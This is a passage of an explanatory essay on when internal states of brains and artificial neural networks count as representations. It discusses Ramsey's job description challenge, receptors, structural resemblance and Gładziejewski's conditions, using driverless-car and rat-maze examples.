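# When an Internal State Counts as a Representation: Vehicles and Targets in Brains and Neural Networks

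## What it means for one thing to stand in for another

A representation is something that stands for, or is about, something else. Familiar examples are maps, sentences, road signs and photographs, which people make for other people to read. Researchers in cognitive science, neuroscience and artificial intelligence also use the word for states inside a brain or a computer, such as a rat's representation of the maze it runs through or a self-driving car's representation of road signs. The idea is that a system can deal with things it has no direct contact with if something inside it stands in for them.

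Martínez's encyclopedia entry *Mental Representation* (2025) dates the modern discussion from Franz Brentano, the Austrian psychologist who in 1874 distinguished mental phenomena by their "direction toward an object." Philosophers have argued ever since about how a state inside the skull can be directed at anything outside it, and the sciences that adopted the word "representation" have not settled on a meaning for it. In *Intro to the Symposium*, their preface to a journal issue on representation in neuroscience and AI, Sprevak and Fallon report little agreement across the fields. They trace some of the trouble to the fact that people learn the concept from maps, diagrams and written language, and assumptions that hold for those do not transfer easily to brain cells or AI systems.

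### Vehicle, target, content and consumer

A driver cannot see into the fuel tank, so he watches a needle on the dashboard and stops for petrol when it gets low. The needle's position is the *vehicle*, the physical state that does the representing. The fuel in that tank is the *target*, the thing the driver applies the vehicle to. The *content* is how the vehicle presents the target, for instance as filling half the tank. The driver is the *consumer*, who uses the vehicle to do a job (keeping the car running) and is guided by the needle instead of the fuel itself. With a road map, the printed lines are the vehicle, the roads around the traveller are the target, the layout the lines depict is the content, and the traveller is the consumer.

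Vehicle and content are easy to distinguish, since a fuel gauge's needle can be orange and six centimetres long without the petrol being either. Target and content are harder to distinguish because they match whenever the representation is accurate. Suppose the needle sticks at the half-way mark while the tank runs down. The target is now a nearly empty tank, but the content is still "half full", and this mismatch is an error.

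Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, uses a chess program to distinguish a representation's target from its content. The program needs to describe the position three moves ahead in an endgame. By mistake it describes a different position, which happens to be a stalemate, and so it discards a move for no good reason. The description is accurate for that stalemate and wrong only for the position the program needed, just as an accurate map of Toronto misleads someone who uses it to drive through Montreal. Cummins concludes that whatever fixes a representation's target must be independent of whatever fixes its content, because if either determined the other, the two would always match and error would be impossible.

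Many writers loosely use "content" for the thing represented. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for AI researchers, calls the lines on a map the vehicle and the territory the content. This usage is harmless when the map is right, but when it is wrong we need separate words for the territory the traveller is in and the territory that would fit the map.

Whether one thing represents another depends largely on whether a consumer uses it that way. A tree's rings vary with its age, so a forester can date the tree by them. But, as Martínez points out, nothing in the tree reads the rings, so they represent nothing to any part of the tree. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, makes a similar point about driftwood. Pieces that the sea happens to leave in the shape of a map to a nearby lake represent nothing while the beach is empty. They become a representation when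 somebody uses them to find the way.

People read maps and gauges, and people already have minds. If a brain state needed a reader of that sort, explaining thinking by inner representations would assume a second thinker inside the first, with inner representations of its own, and so on without end. A consumer that is just another working part avoids this regress. *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations* (Gładziejewski, 2015) gives an example, taken from Ramsey, who took it from Cummins, of a car that has to get through an S-shaped track without a driver. Inside the car is a plate with an S-shaped groove and a rudder fitted into the groove. As the car rolls forward, the rudder moves along the groove, and its changes of direction turn the steering wheel and with it the front wheels. The groove is the vehicle, the track is the target, and the steering wheel is the consumer,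 although no part of the car understands anything. The steering wheel has no contact with the track and turns as the groove makes it turn, so the car gets through because the groove and track have the same shape. On a track that bends differently, the car hits the wall. For Gładziejewski, the content is then the track on which the groove would have worked, and the target is the track on which the car crashed.

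### Mechanisms and what their parts do

Explaining the car in this way is an instance of *mechanistic explanation*, which shows how a system's capacity results from its parts, their activities and the way they fit together in space and time. The entry on the subject in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a mantle clock with a pile of sand. Rearranging the grains does not change the pile's mass, which is the sum of theirs, but a clock with its wheels rearranged does not keep time. The entry also separates the question of how a capacity arose from the question of how it works now. For example, one can ask how children come to be able to recall episodes from their lives, or how a person stores such an episode. Inner representations are meant to help answer the second kind of question.

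A part of a mechanism has to contribute to what the mechanism does, not just correlate with it. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it. Blood flow in the brain rises when people perform a mental task, but it does not follow that this change is part of how they perform it. Philosophers dispute what contributing requires. One influential proposal is that a part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole and engaging the whole changes the part. Critics have called this proposal incoherent and offered alternatives.

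A part's *component function* is its contribution to the capacity under study. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but in the mechanism that circulates blood, its function is to pump, because only the pumping moves the blood. A doctor can use the noise to diagnose disease, but that contributes to medicine, not circulation. Gładziejewski builds on this notion of function, which depends only on what a part does in the system now. Martínez describes another tradition, in which the function of a biological or designed device is the effect it is supposed to have, so a heart that fails to pump is malfunctioning. Many in this tradition appeal to the heart's evolutionary history to determine what it is supposed to do. On both notions, the heart's function is to pump.

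If representations are parts of mechanisms, then to be a representation is to have a certain function as a component. Ward (2026) starts from the same premise, that a physical state represents if and only if it plays a particular functional role in the system around it. Gładziejewski concludes that a whole mechanism is representational if and only if at least one of its parts has the function, within that mechanism, of representing something. In the car, the groove has this function, so the mechanism is representational even if the axles and tyres represent nothing.

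A scientist who claims that an internal state is a representation needs to explain what the state does that amounts to representing. Ramsey calls this demand the job description challenge. He illustrates it with a biologist who announces that some organ contains a pump and, when colleagues ask how it pumps, replies that it soaks up a chemical. The biologist has described a sponge, even if the theory calls it a pump.

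### Whether brains represent, and what that would mean

Gładziejewski separates two questions that debates about representation tend to conflate. One is whether representations help to explain cognition. They may not help to explain some abilities, such as catching a ball, an example that Martínez discusses. A fielder might calculate where the ball will land from its starting position and acceleration, and run there. Or the fielder might run so that the ball appears to move at a constant velocity, which would bring them to the right spot without any inner stand-in for the landing point. Experiments are needed to find out which method fielders use.

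The other question is what would make an explanation representational. Gładziejewski argues that this question has to come first, since no experiment can show whether a fielder's brain contains representations until somebody has said what would count as one. Philosophers also can't simply defer to scientists' use of the word. Ramsey imagines a theorist who tries to explain some mental ability without representations, using purely mechanical processes in which certain inner states respond to certain inputs. On one popular usage, those states represent the inputs, so the theory counts as representational anyway. If every possible theory of the mind counts as representational, it is no discovery that a particular one does. Ramsey complains that "representation" often means little more than "inner" or "causally relevant".

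An account of what it is to function as a representation does not explain what gives a particular representation its content. Theories of content try to explain that. Ramsey illustrates the difference with a compass. Someone could know that the needle's position depends on magnetic north without knowing how a walker uses it to find the way.

### Neural networks in outline

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many simple steps. The steps come in *layers*, each made of units. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. An *activation vector* is the list of numbers that a layer's units produce for one input. A *pattern of activations* is the collection of activation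 vectors at one place in the network across all the inputs of a task. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation vector for each token at each layer. Additional steps carry information from one token's vector to another's.

A network's weights start out random, and a training procedure adjusts them little by little to improve the network's score on an *objective*. For an image classifier, the objective may be to give each picture its correct label. For a large language model, during the longest phase of training, it is to predict the next token. Engineers specify how the network is scored, and training finds whatever intermediate activation vectors help to raise the score. Because nobody designs these vectors by hand, researchers can still make discoveries about them.

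*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a rough order in networks trained on images. Early layers may come to detect edges, while later layers respond to parts of objects and larger structures in the scene. In language models, according to *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025), some units become active for places, expressions of time or particular grammatical structures. Researchers often call such things "features", and *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects passages in which a single paper uses the word both for something inside the network, such as a curve detector, and for something in the picture, such as a cat's eyes and whiskers. The detector is a candidate vehicle, and features of the picture such as whiskers are what a vehicle may be about.

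### A thin sense of the word and a demanding one

In machine learning, "representation" usually means any activation vector. Landau and Keren quote a 2015 paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues that introduced deep learning as a family of "representation-learning" methods, in which each layer turns the representation below it into a slightly more abstract one. According to *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), an internal state in this thin sense represents anything it carries information about, so any non-constant function of some data represents those data. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.

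The thin sense earns its keep. It lets researchers ask, for example, whether a layer has kept everything in the input that matters for a task and thrown away the rest, and they can answer without first settling what representation really is. What it lacks shows up in the mathematics of information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the standard measure, the mutual information of two variables X and Y:

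I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise in learning its value, and H(X | Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. A tank that is either full or empty, with equal chances, has an entropy of one bit. A working gauge leaves no surprise, so it carries one bit about the tank. But the measure is symmetrical, so the tank also carries one bit about the gauge, though we wouldn't say the tank represents the gauge. The measure also doesn't distinguish a correct dial from a mislabelled one. If someone swaps the letters E and F, the gauge still carries one bit about the tank, but a driver who trusts the dial runs out of petrol. Baker and colleagues make the same point about people who put on glasses that flip the image entering their eyes. Their visual states depend on the scene as tightly as before, yet they reach to the left for things on the right.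 Information alone gives no grounds for saying that these states misrepresent the scene.

The thin sense of representation also fails to settle what a state is about. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. In the thin sense, such a cell represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of surface texture, all at once. Yetman notes that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A traveller's use of the map has nothing to do with ink, and on Yetman's account the map does not represent the ink.

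In the demanding sense, a representation must have a function as well as carry information. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) observes that a rock conveys information just as a thermometer does, and offers the natural reply that the thermometer also has the function of representing temperature. Some interpretability researchers have adopted a similar standard. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves the word "representation" for activations that carry information about a property of the input, that the model uses for that information in performing its task, and that could misrepresent the property. Machine learning researchers usually call something a representation without requiring it to meet such a standard.

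Baker and colleagues see the stricter conceptions as suited to different research from the thin one, not as more correct. That seems right, as long as nobody uses evidence for representation in the thin sense to draw conclusions about representation in the demanding sense. Landau and Keren think this has already happened. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) compared networks by checking whether pairs of inputs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in another. The match grew as the networks got larger and better, even between networks trained on images and networks trained on text, and the paper proposed that the networks were converging on the structure of a single underlying reality. In 2026, Gröger and colleagues found that larger networks offer more room for chance correlations, and that many of the reported matches disappeared after a correction for this,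 though some more local ones remained. Landau and Keren's objection would hold even if every match had survived, because knowing that two networks group their inputs in the same way doesn't settle what the states of either one stand for. Finding that out requires looking at what the rest of the network does with those states.

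## What a component must do to count as a representation

Ramsey's job description challenge is to explain, in terms of causes and mechanisms, what a state does that amounts to representing. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the first chapter of his 2007 book, Ramsey argues that meeting this challenge is more urgent than explaining how states get their content. Psychologists can leave content to philosophers for a while and still have a representational theory, but if they can't explain what a state does as a representation, they have given no reason to think that the theory is about representations at all.

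### What would meet the challenge

An account of what a component must do to count as a representation can be too demanding or too loose. If only a mind could do the job, the account reintroduces an inner reader and explains nothing. If many ordinary things could do it, the account makes representation trivial. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) calls the need to avoid both errors the "Goldilocks Constraint". Ramsey thinks most proposals are too loose. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, proposed that X designates Y for a process if the process takes X as input and then behaves in a way that depends on Y. Ramsey replies that his digestion sometimes takes a cold beer as input and then behaves in a way that depends on what else he has eaten, so by Newell's definition the beer designates that food.

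Ramsey doubts that any tidy definition will do better. He thinks the word covers a cluster of things, among them maps, memories and hand signals, that share various features but have no common essence. To test a supposed representation, he describes how it works and then asks whether it recognisably functions as one. To scientists who object that they can use words as they like, Ramsey offers the example of a "representational theory of disease" in which the representations turn out to be viruses and bacteria. The theory could be right about what makes people ill even though nothing in it would function as a representation. Ward reports that Robert Rupert disagrees and holds that a scientific notion of representation need not match the everyday one. But a scientist who gives up the everyday notion is no longer entitled to explain a mistake by saying that the system had a false representation.

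Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, identifies three requirements in Ramsey's job description for representations. A representation must have content that does not depend on an interpreter, and it must interact causally with other states. Its content must also matter to how the system works, or at least to the best explanation of how it works. Sprevak observes that Ramsey's argument relies mostly on this last requirement.

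### Receptors as causal mediators

Ramsey thinks much of neuroscience relies on the *receptor notion*, the idea that a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. In *Representation Re-construed*, Akagi lists Ramsey's examples, which include cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, cells in the frog that respond to flies, and the mechanism that closes a Venus flytrap.

The frog's cells became famous through *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, a 1959 paper by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues. It describes nerve fibres that respond best when a small, dark object enters view, stops, and then moves intermittently. Changing the lighting or moving a picture of grass and flowers behind the object does not affect their response. The researchers were tempted to call the fibres "bug perceivers". The flytrap, a plant, has sensitive hairs on its leaves, and a leaf snaps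 shut when an insect brushes against them. On the receptor notion, the frog's fibre and the state that the insect triggers in the plant both represent an insect.

Ramsey argues that a state does not represent something merely by responding to it reliably and causing a behavior. When a fly moves, a cell in the frog fires, and the firing makes the frog's tongue shoot out. For Ramsey, this causal chain is a complete explanation, without any mention of what the firing means. In *Representation Reconsidered* he calls such states relay circuits or causal mediators, meaning middle links between a condition and a response. The immune system also reacts reliably to infections, but its function is not to represent them. In a passage that Ward quotes, Ramsey complains that if receptors like the frog's cell were representations, it would be a "remarkably boring thesis" that cognition involves representations,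 because it would mean only that certain conditions trigger certain states.

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to strengthen the receptor notion. On his view, a state represents a condition if it depends on that condition and has a place in the system because of that dependence. Evolution presumably connected the frog's cell to the tongue because the cell fires when there are flies about. Ramsey's counterexample, which Sprevak finds powerful, is the firing pin of a gun. The pin's movement depends on the trigger, and the gunsmith put it there for that reason, but it doesn't represent the trigger. Ramsey also rejects a principle behind Dretske's view, that a part installed because it carries information has the function of carrying information. The gunsmith needs a pin that moves when the trigger moves, and such a pin does its job whether or not it informs anything.

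*Representation Reconsidered* illustrates the contrast with two driverless cars that both get through the same S-shaped track. One is the car with the groove and the rudder. The other has rods, and when the wall pushes a rod inwards, the steering wheel turns the opposite way. The wall itself steers the car with the rods, while in the other car the groove takes the wall's place. Ramsey connects this with a distinction the American philosopher Charles Peirce drew between icons, which stand for things they resemble, and indices, which stand for things that cause them. Ramsey thinks a mechanism can use an icon, but not an index, without a mind to interpret it.

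In Ramsey's view, classical theories, which explain thinking by symbols that make up a model of the world, do posit representations. He thinks much of neuroscience posits relays and calls them representations, as does connectionism, which models thinking with artificial neural networks. Ramsey recalls asking connectionists in San Diego in the 1980s how the nodes inside their networks functioned as representations. They often shrugged and asked, "what else could they be doing?" He accepts that these theories may still be true if they stop describing relays as representations.

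### Defences of receptors

Sprevak agrees that firing pins represent nothing, but he doesn't think it follows that neuroscience can do without representations. Ramsey accepts that inner models represent because an agent uses them to reason about the world, and the reasoning succeeds because they stand in for the world. Sprevak sees no reason why receptors can't be part of such a model. Scientists treat an edge-detecting cell's activity as part of a wider model of the scene, not as an isolated alarm, and as a surrogate for the edge when the agent reasons about what is there. The correlation between cell and edge might then determine what the cell's activity is about, while the agent's use of that activity makes it a representation.

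This seems right, but it supports counting a receptor as a representation only when the receptor feeds a wider model of the environment. The hairs of a flytrap feed no such model. Even for a cell in the visual cortex, showing that it responds to edges doesn't show that anything uses its activity as part of such a model.

Akagi points out that scientists never say that firing pins represent triggers, so they can't be following the bare receptor notion. He proposes that they ascribe a representation when some condition reliably causes a state and the state belongs to a mechanism that produces an organism's behaviour. Seeing a system as an organism, in his sense, means attributing goals and behaviour to it, and believing that the behaviour serves the goals and that mechanisms inside the system produce it. Frogs fit this description easily, guns hardly at all, and Herbert, a robot that collected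 drinks cans around a laboratory at MIT, falls somewhere in between. Akagi thinks that the more willing people are to treat Herbert as a creature with goals, the more willing they are to say that it represents a can.

Akagi stresses that his account describes when scientists ascribe representations and leaves open whether they are right to. Even if a frog's cell and a gun's firing pin played the same role in their mechanisms, people would find it easier to see the frog as a creature with goals. So Akagi explains why scientists avoid Ramsey's absurd cases, but he doesn't meet Ramsey's challenge in its original form. The flytrap is also a difficult case for his account, since a plant that catches its food can look like a creature with goals or like a spring-loaded box. In *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, the philosopher Marc Artiga avoids the difficulty by accepting what Ramsey finds absurd,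 that detectors, including the flytrap's, are genuine representations.

### Structural resemblance

Gładziejewski agrees with Ramsey about receptors and bases his own job description on maps. A map resembles the terrain, guides the traveller, is useful for planning at home, and can be found to be wrong when the traveller ends up in the wrong place. Gładziejewski turns each of these four features into a condition on a component of a mechanism. He claims that the conditions are jointly sufficient, because a component that meets all of them works enough like a map to count as a representation. He doesn't offer them as a definition, since he shares Ramsey's doubts about definitions. The philosopher Jonny Lee defends a similar mechanistic account, which also allows for other ways of representing.

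*Structural resemblance* is a match between two sets of relations. Gładziejewski adopts a definition that Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie published in 2004. They treat the vehicle and the target as two systems:

S_V = (V, R_V) and S_O = (O, R_O)

Here V is the set of the vehicle's parts and R_V is a set of relations among them, while O and R_O are the same for the target. The two systems resemble each other if, for at least some of the parts and some of the relations, there is a one-to-one mapping f from V to O and a one-to-one mapping g from R_V to R_O such that, for any mapped relation r and mapped parts v₁ and v₂,

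if r(v₁, v₂), then g(r)(f(v₁), f(v₂)).

Relations among three or more parts work the same way. In the car, V contains points along the groove and O contains points along the track. The function f pairs each point in the groove with the point the same fraction of the way along the track. If a left-hand bend lies between two points in the groove, one also lies between the matching points on the track, so the groove meets the condition. A relation in V can differ in kind from the matching relation in O. On a weather map, for example, the spacing of the lines corresponds to how steeply the air pressure changes.

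The definition requires only some parts and relations to match, so it covers sketchy maps but also many things that represent nothing. Sprevak notes that the letters on his car's number plate match the letters of his dog's name in structure. Resemblance is also symmetric, so the track resembles the groove too. Gładziejewski therefore adds that the component's success at its job must depend on the resemblance because of how the mechanism works, not by luck. The groove steers the car well only if it matches the track, but the track has no job in the car that depends on matching the groove. Philosophers dispute whether the resemblance itself causes the success. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, doubts that the notion can separate real representations from trivial ones, however it is interpreted.

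### A consumer for the vehicle to guide

By *action guidance*, Gładziejewski means that the vehicle guides a consumer, another component of the same mechanism. He defines a consumer by three clauses, and the steering wheel satisfies them all:

1. It has a function, and its success depends on conditions outside the mechanism. The steering wheel has to turn the front wheels to suit the bends in the track.
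2. It has no causal coupling with those conditions, but it does have one with the vehicle. The rudder in the groove turns the steering wheel, and the track does not.
3. It works properly on condition that the vehicle resembles the outside conditions. The steering wheel turns at the right moments only if the groove has the shape of the track.

The groove thus guides the steering wheel directly and the car indirectly. "Action" here includes making a decision or sorting things into categories. Gładziejewski takes the idea of a consumer from the philosopher Ruth Millikan but drops her requirement that a consumer get its function from its evolutionary history. A groove-steered car that came together by accident would therefore qualify.

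Resemblance and guidance are not enough to make a component a representation. A key opens a door only if its shape matches the lock's, but nobody would say that the key represents the lock. Gładziejewski, who takes the example from François Tonneau, adds two more conditions to exclude such cases.

### Working without contact

*Decouplability* is the ability to guide action without a causal connection to the target, as a map can when it is used hundreds of miles from the place it shows. Gładziejewski divides it into two grades. A vehicle is *weakly* decouplable if it can guide action while neither it nor its consumer has a causal connection with the target, and *strongly* decouplable if it can do so while the whole system has no such connection. He requires only the weak grade, which a key fails because it works by touching the lock. The definition of a consumer already rules out a causal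 connection between consumer and target, so this condition adds that the vehicle has none either.

The groove is weakly decouplable because the track doesn't act on the groove or the steering wheel. It is not strongly decouplable because it does nothing useful until the car is on the track. To illustrate strong decouplability, Gładziejewski imagines a car that contains a miniature track and a miniature of itself. Before setting off, it tries one groove after another in the miniature car and selects the one that works best. The miniature guides the car's future behavior while the car is still off the real track.

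"No causal connection" can't be quite literal, even for the simple car, because its wheels roll on the track and this forward motion carries the rudder along the groove. But the shape of the track doesn't affect which way the rudder turns. If someone moved one of the bends, the car would steer exactly as before and hit the wall, while the car with the rods would respond to the new bend at once. The frog's cell is like the rods, at least in ordinary use, because light from the fly sets it off.

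Other philosophers set a higher standard. John Haugeland held that a representation can do its job even when its target is not "reliably present and manifest" to the system. Andy Clark and Rick Grush looked for inner states that a system can use off-line, for instance to plan. The car with the miniature meets this standard, but the groove does not, as Gładziejewski's own discussion implies, because the track is present to the car as a whole whenever the groove is in use.

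Ward has compiled a table of what philosophers have meant by decouplability, and they disagree about what must be independent of what. For Tyler Burge, a perceptual state must be independent of any particular stimulation of the sense organs. When a friend walks away, we see her as staying the same size even though her image on the retina shrinks, and Burge closely associates such *constancies* with perceptual representation. The frog's fibres seem to have a little of this independence, since their response doesn't depend on lighting or background, although it still depends on contact with the fly. A state might therefore be decouplable in Burge's sense but not in Gładziejewski's, so calling it decouplable is not very informative without specifying what it is decouplable from.

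### Detecting error

Gładziejewski's remaining condition is that the system can detect when its representation is wrong. He takes it from Mark Bickhard, who argued that no organism can step outside itself to check its inner states against the world. But it can register when an action fails. If the action would have succeeded with an accurate representation, its failure is a sign that the representation was inaccurate.

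The simple groove-steered car does not meet this condition. On the wrong track it runs into the wall, and nothing inside it registers the collision. Gładziejewski describes two ways to add error detection, both building on the car with the miniature. One is to put sensors on the car's sides that send a signal whenever it touches the wall. After a certain number of bumps, a detector stops the car and starts a new round of trials to find a better groove. The other is to give the miniature and the full-sized car the same infrared sensors, which measure the distance to the walls on each side. The miniature's readings serve as a prediction, and the car stops if its own readings differ from them by too much. This device could catch a bad groove before the car hits anything. Both devices only have to respond to the error, as a receptor does, without representing it, so the condition doesn't start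 a new regress.

The car that philosophers use to explain inner representation therefore meets three of the four conditions. Missing one doesn't strictly show that the groove fails to represent, because the conditions are only jointly sufficient. But Gładziejewski doesn't always treat them that way. He also writes that a mechanism "needs" the resources to detect error to be genuinely representational. When he considers whether his account is too restrictive, one of his answers is that it has to be this restrictive to meet Ramsey's challenge.

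His other answer is that at least two theories of the brain describe internal models that meet all four conditions. In Grush's *emulation theory*, the brain contains a model of the body that predicts the sensory results of a movement. The brain compares these predictions with the actual feedback, and it can also run the model off-line to imagine or plan. In *predictive coding*, the brain uses a model of the hidden causes of its sensory signals to predict those signals, and it revises the model when the predictions are wrong. These examples show that the conditions can be met, but they don't help with simpler systems, which might use a stand-in without being able to check it.

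Error detection looks too strict a requirement for such systems. Suppose one of two copies of the simple car has bump sensors and a switch that stops the engine. Both cars get through the right track for the same reason, and both hit the wall on the wrong track for the same reason. The switch makes a difference only after the crash, so it is hard to see how it could determine whether the groove was standing in for the track during the run. Bickhard's argument supports a weaker conclusion, that a system without feedback can't correct its representations. This matters for explaining learning, but it doesn't show that the system has no representations to correct. The groove can be wrong even if nothing detects the error, because the steering wheel's success depends on the track having a particular shape.

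Error detection is also less demanding than it sounds. A flytrap that has closed on something inedible reopens after a day or so if nothing keeps moving against its hairs. The plant in effect detects its failures, yet it has nothing like a map. A failed action also doesn't always show that the representation was at fault. A car with a flat tyre might hit the walls and discard an accurate groove. When a system adjusts an inner state after its actions fail, this is some evidence that it relies on the state's accuracy. The condition seems more useful as evidence of this kind than as a test every representation must pass.

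### States that direct action

The examples so far describe how things are. Ward argues that philosophers have neglected *directive* states, such as intentions and motor commands, which shape what a system does. Everyday examples of directive representations include blueprints and the footprints on the floor of an airport scanner that show travellers where to stand. Existing answers to Ramsey's challenge don't clearly apply to directive representations. A command to grasp a cup need not track anything in the environment, and it isn't obvious what it would be a surrogate for.

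Ward calls the directive counterpart of a receptor a *trigger*, a state that reliably brings about a specific behaviour. For example, when a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, a muscle becomes more likely to contract. Ward denies that the firing represents a command to contract, since it simply causes the contraction. Similarly, the heart's beating distributes oxygen around the body without commanding the blood to distribute it.

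On Ward's account, a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and can do so through different behaviours. Her example is a state of the premotor cortex, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. The state leads a monkey to grasp an object, but the monkey may use different fingers or move its arm along a different path, depending on the object and where its hand starts. Describing the state as representing the grasp helps to explain how the monkey reliably grasps objects even though the movements it needs vary. The contribution is specific if small changes to the state make small changes to the outcome. This excludes states of the cerebellum that keep the body balanced, which contribute to throwing a ball but also to many other actions. A state that has always produced the same movement still counts if it would have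 produced a different one had something blocked the arm.

The groove fails this test. It produces one fixed series of turns, so if a fallen branch blocked the way, it could not get the car to the end any other way. If the groove represents anything, it represents the shape of the track, not the goal of reaching the end.

Ward acknowledges that it is hard to say what counts as a different behaviour. A motor neuron meets its muscle at many junctions, and a heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute. If each variation is a separate behaviour, then triggers are representations after all. Burge's constancies face the same problem, because an object seen from a millimetre further away is, strictly, a new stimulus. One reply is that researchers' purposes determine which differences matter, but then whether a state represents depends on what they are trying to explain. The other is that two behaviours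 differ only if a consumer in the system treats them differently, which Ward admits may turn out to be circular. She leaves both replies open. She also accepts that her account would deny content to many states that neuroscientists say represent motor commands or goals. She considers this an advantage, because she thinks scientists ascribe such content too freely.

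## Whether resemblance to the target causes success

If we explain the groove-steered car's success by the shape that the groove and track share, we treat a resemblance as a cause. This is odd, because it is the groove that pushes the rudder, not its resemblance to the track. If the resemblance makes no difference to what happens, it is only something an observer notices and can't help make the groove a representation. This matters because, as Artiga notes, philosophers turned to structure partly to answer the complaint that theories of representation count too many things as representations.

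Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, argue that resemblance can literally cause success. They start from Peter Godfrey-Smith and Nicholas Shea's idea of *exploitable similarity*, a similarity that a system can rely on to get things done, and try to make "rely on" precise.

### Similarity as a cause

They use the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, on which a cause is something one could manipulate to change something else. X causes Y if and only if, in some background circumstances, an intervention on X alone would change Y. The intervention must affect Y only through X and must not be correlated with other causes of Y. By this test, a barometer's needle doesn't cause storms, since pushing it down doesn't bring one on.

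Gładziejewski and Miłkowski claim that when a system exploits a structural similarity between vehicle and target, interventions that raise or lower the degree of similarity change the mechanism's success at its task in the same direction. Success might be measured by how often the system reaches a certain level of performance, or how likely it is to do so.

The claim that greater similarity to the target increases success applies only within a limited range. Above some level, more similarity stops helping and may do harm. A map that reproduced every detail of a city would be too cumbersome to use, and a statistical model that matches past data too closely predicts new cases badly because it has fitted the random variation in those data.

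### The rat's map

Their main example is the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps rats find their way. It contains *place cells*, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a particular spot. According to a widely discussed hypothesis, the closer two cells' spots are, the more the cells tend to fire together, so the cells jointly form a map.

The experiment that would test whether resemblance causes success is imaginary. An experimenter puts a rat in a maze it has already learned, distorts the pattern of joint firing among its place cells by a known amount, and counts how often the rat finds food. If the rat exploits the similarity between this pattern and the maze, its performance should drop in proportion to the distortion. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski cite real findings that rats store separate maps for different mazes, and that their place cells sometimes fire in sequences that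 match possible routes while the rats are asleep or planning. But neither finding comes from changing the similarity and measuring the effect on success. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski write only that the sequences "presumably" serve as a basis for planning.

### A maze of four places

In an invented example of what the experiment would look for, a maze has four places, A, B, C and D, with corridors joining A to B, B to C, and C to D. The rat's map has four cells, a, b, c and d, with links from a to b, b to c, and c to d. The similarity score is the number of pairs of places, out of six, on which the map and maze agree, either because both have a connection or because neither does. Here the score is six out of six.

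The rat then gets six tasks, one for each pair of places. In each, it has to travel from one place in the pair to the other. It plans the shortest route on its map and follows it, and it fails if it meets a wall. With this map it succeeds at all six.

Now suppose an experimenter cuts the link between c and d and links b to d instead. The map then differs from the maze on two pairs, so the similarity falls to four out of six. The rat succeeds at only three tasks. Every trip to or from D fails, because the rat tries to go directly between B and D, where there is a wall.

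In a second maze, however, corridors join B to each of the other three places. The original map has a similarity of four to this maze and the altered map has a similarity of six, so the same change to the rat's brain now raises its success from three tasks to six. The table also includes a third, scrambled map with links from a to c, a to d, and b to d.

| Map | First maze: similarity | First maze: success | Second maze: similarity | Second maze: success |
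|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6/6 | 6/6 | 4/6 | 3/6 |
| Altered | 4/6 | 3/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| Scrambled | 0/6 | 0/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

Across both mazes, the success scores are 0, 1, 3 and 6 for similarity scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6, respectively. Success rises with similarity, but not proportionally.

The score is crude because it counts every pair equally. In the first maze, a map that lacks the link between c and d scores five, and the rat succeeds three times because it can't plan a route to or from D. A map with all the right links plus a false one between a and c also scores five, but with this map the rat succeeds four times. A real experiment would therefore need a measure of similarity that gives most weight to the relations the rat uses.

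### Whether the map alone does the work

The only way to change a resemblance is to change one of the things that resemble each other. An objector could therefore say that the map's structure causes the rat's success and that the resemblance contributes nothing to it.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that this confuses what an animal does with whether it succeeds. The map's structure and the rat's starting point and goal determine which way the rat turns, but whether those turns lead to food also depends on the maze. Woodward requires a causal relation to be systematic, so that particular values of the cause go with particular values of the effect, and stable across a range of circumstances. The relation between the map's structure and success is neither, since the altered map gives three successes in one maze and six in the other. The relation between similarity and success holds in both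 mazes.

If similarity between map and maze matters, an experimenter should also be able to lower the rat's success by rebuilding the maze and leaving the rat's brain alone. In the example, keeping the original map but switching from the first maze to the second cuts success from six to three, exactly as altering the map does in the first maze. Changing both together leaves success at six. Strictly, none of these interventions changes similarity "and no other variable", because each changes the map or the maze. But success varies with the match between map and maze whichever of them changes, which is good evidence that the match matters.

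Matej Kohár's version of the objection, as Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) report it in *Meaning from matching*, is that similarity depends entirely on the vehicle's structure, so that structure is enough to explain success. They reply that similarity is a relation between two things and can't depend on only one of them. Kohár also argues that mechanistic explanations should refer only to what lies within the mechanism. Mamak and Miłkowski think this restriction is arbitrary, since it would rule out a mechanistic explanation of accurate perception, which also involves the perceived object. They seem right about explaining success, but the map is enough to explain the rat's movements, whether or not it resembles the maze.

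### Morgan's argument from the thermostat

Even if resemblance can cause success, it may do so in devices that nobody wants to call representational. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, argues that receptors, which Ramsey dismisses as causal relays, are structural representations.

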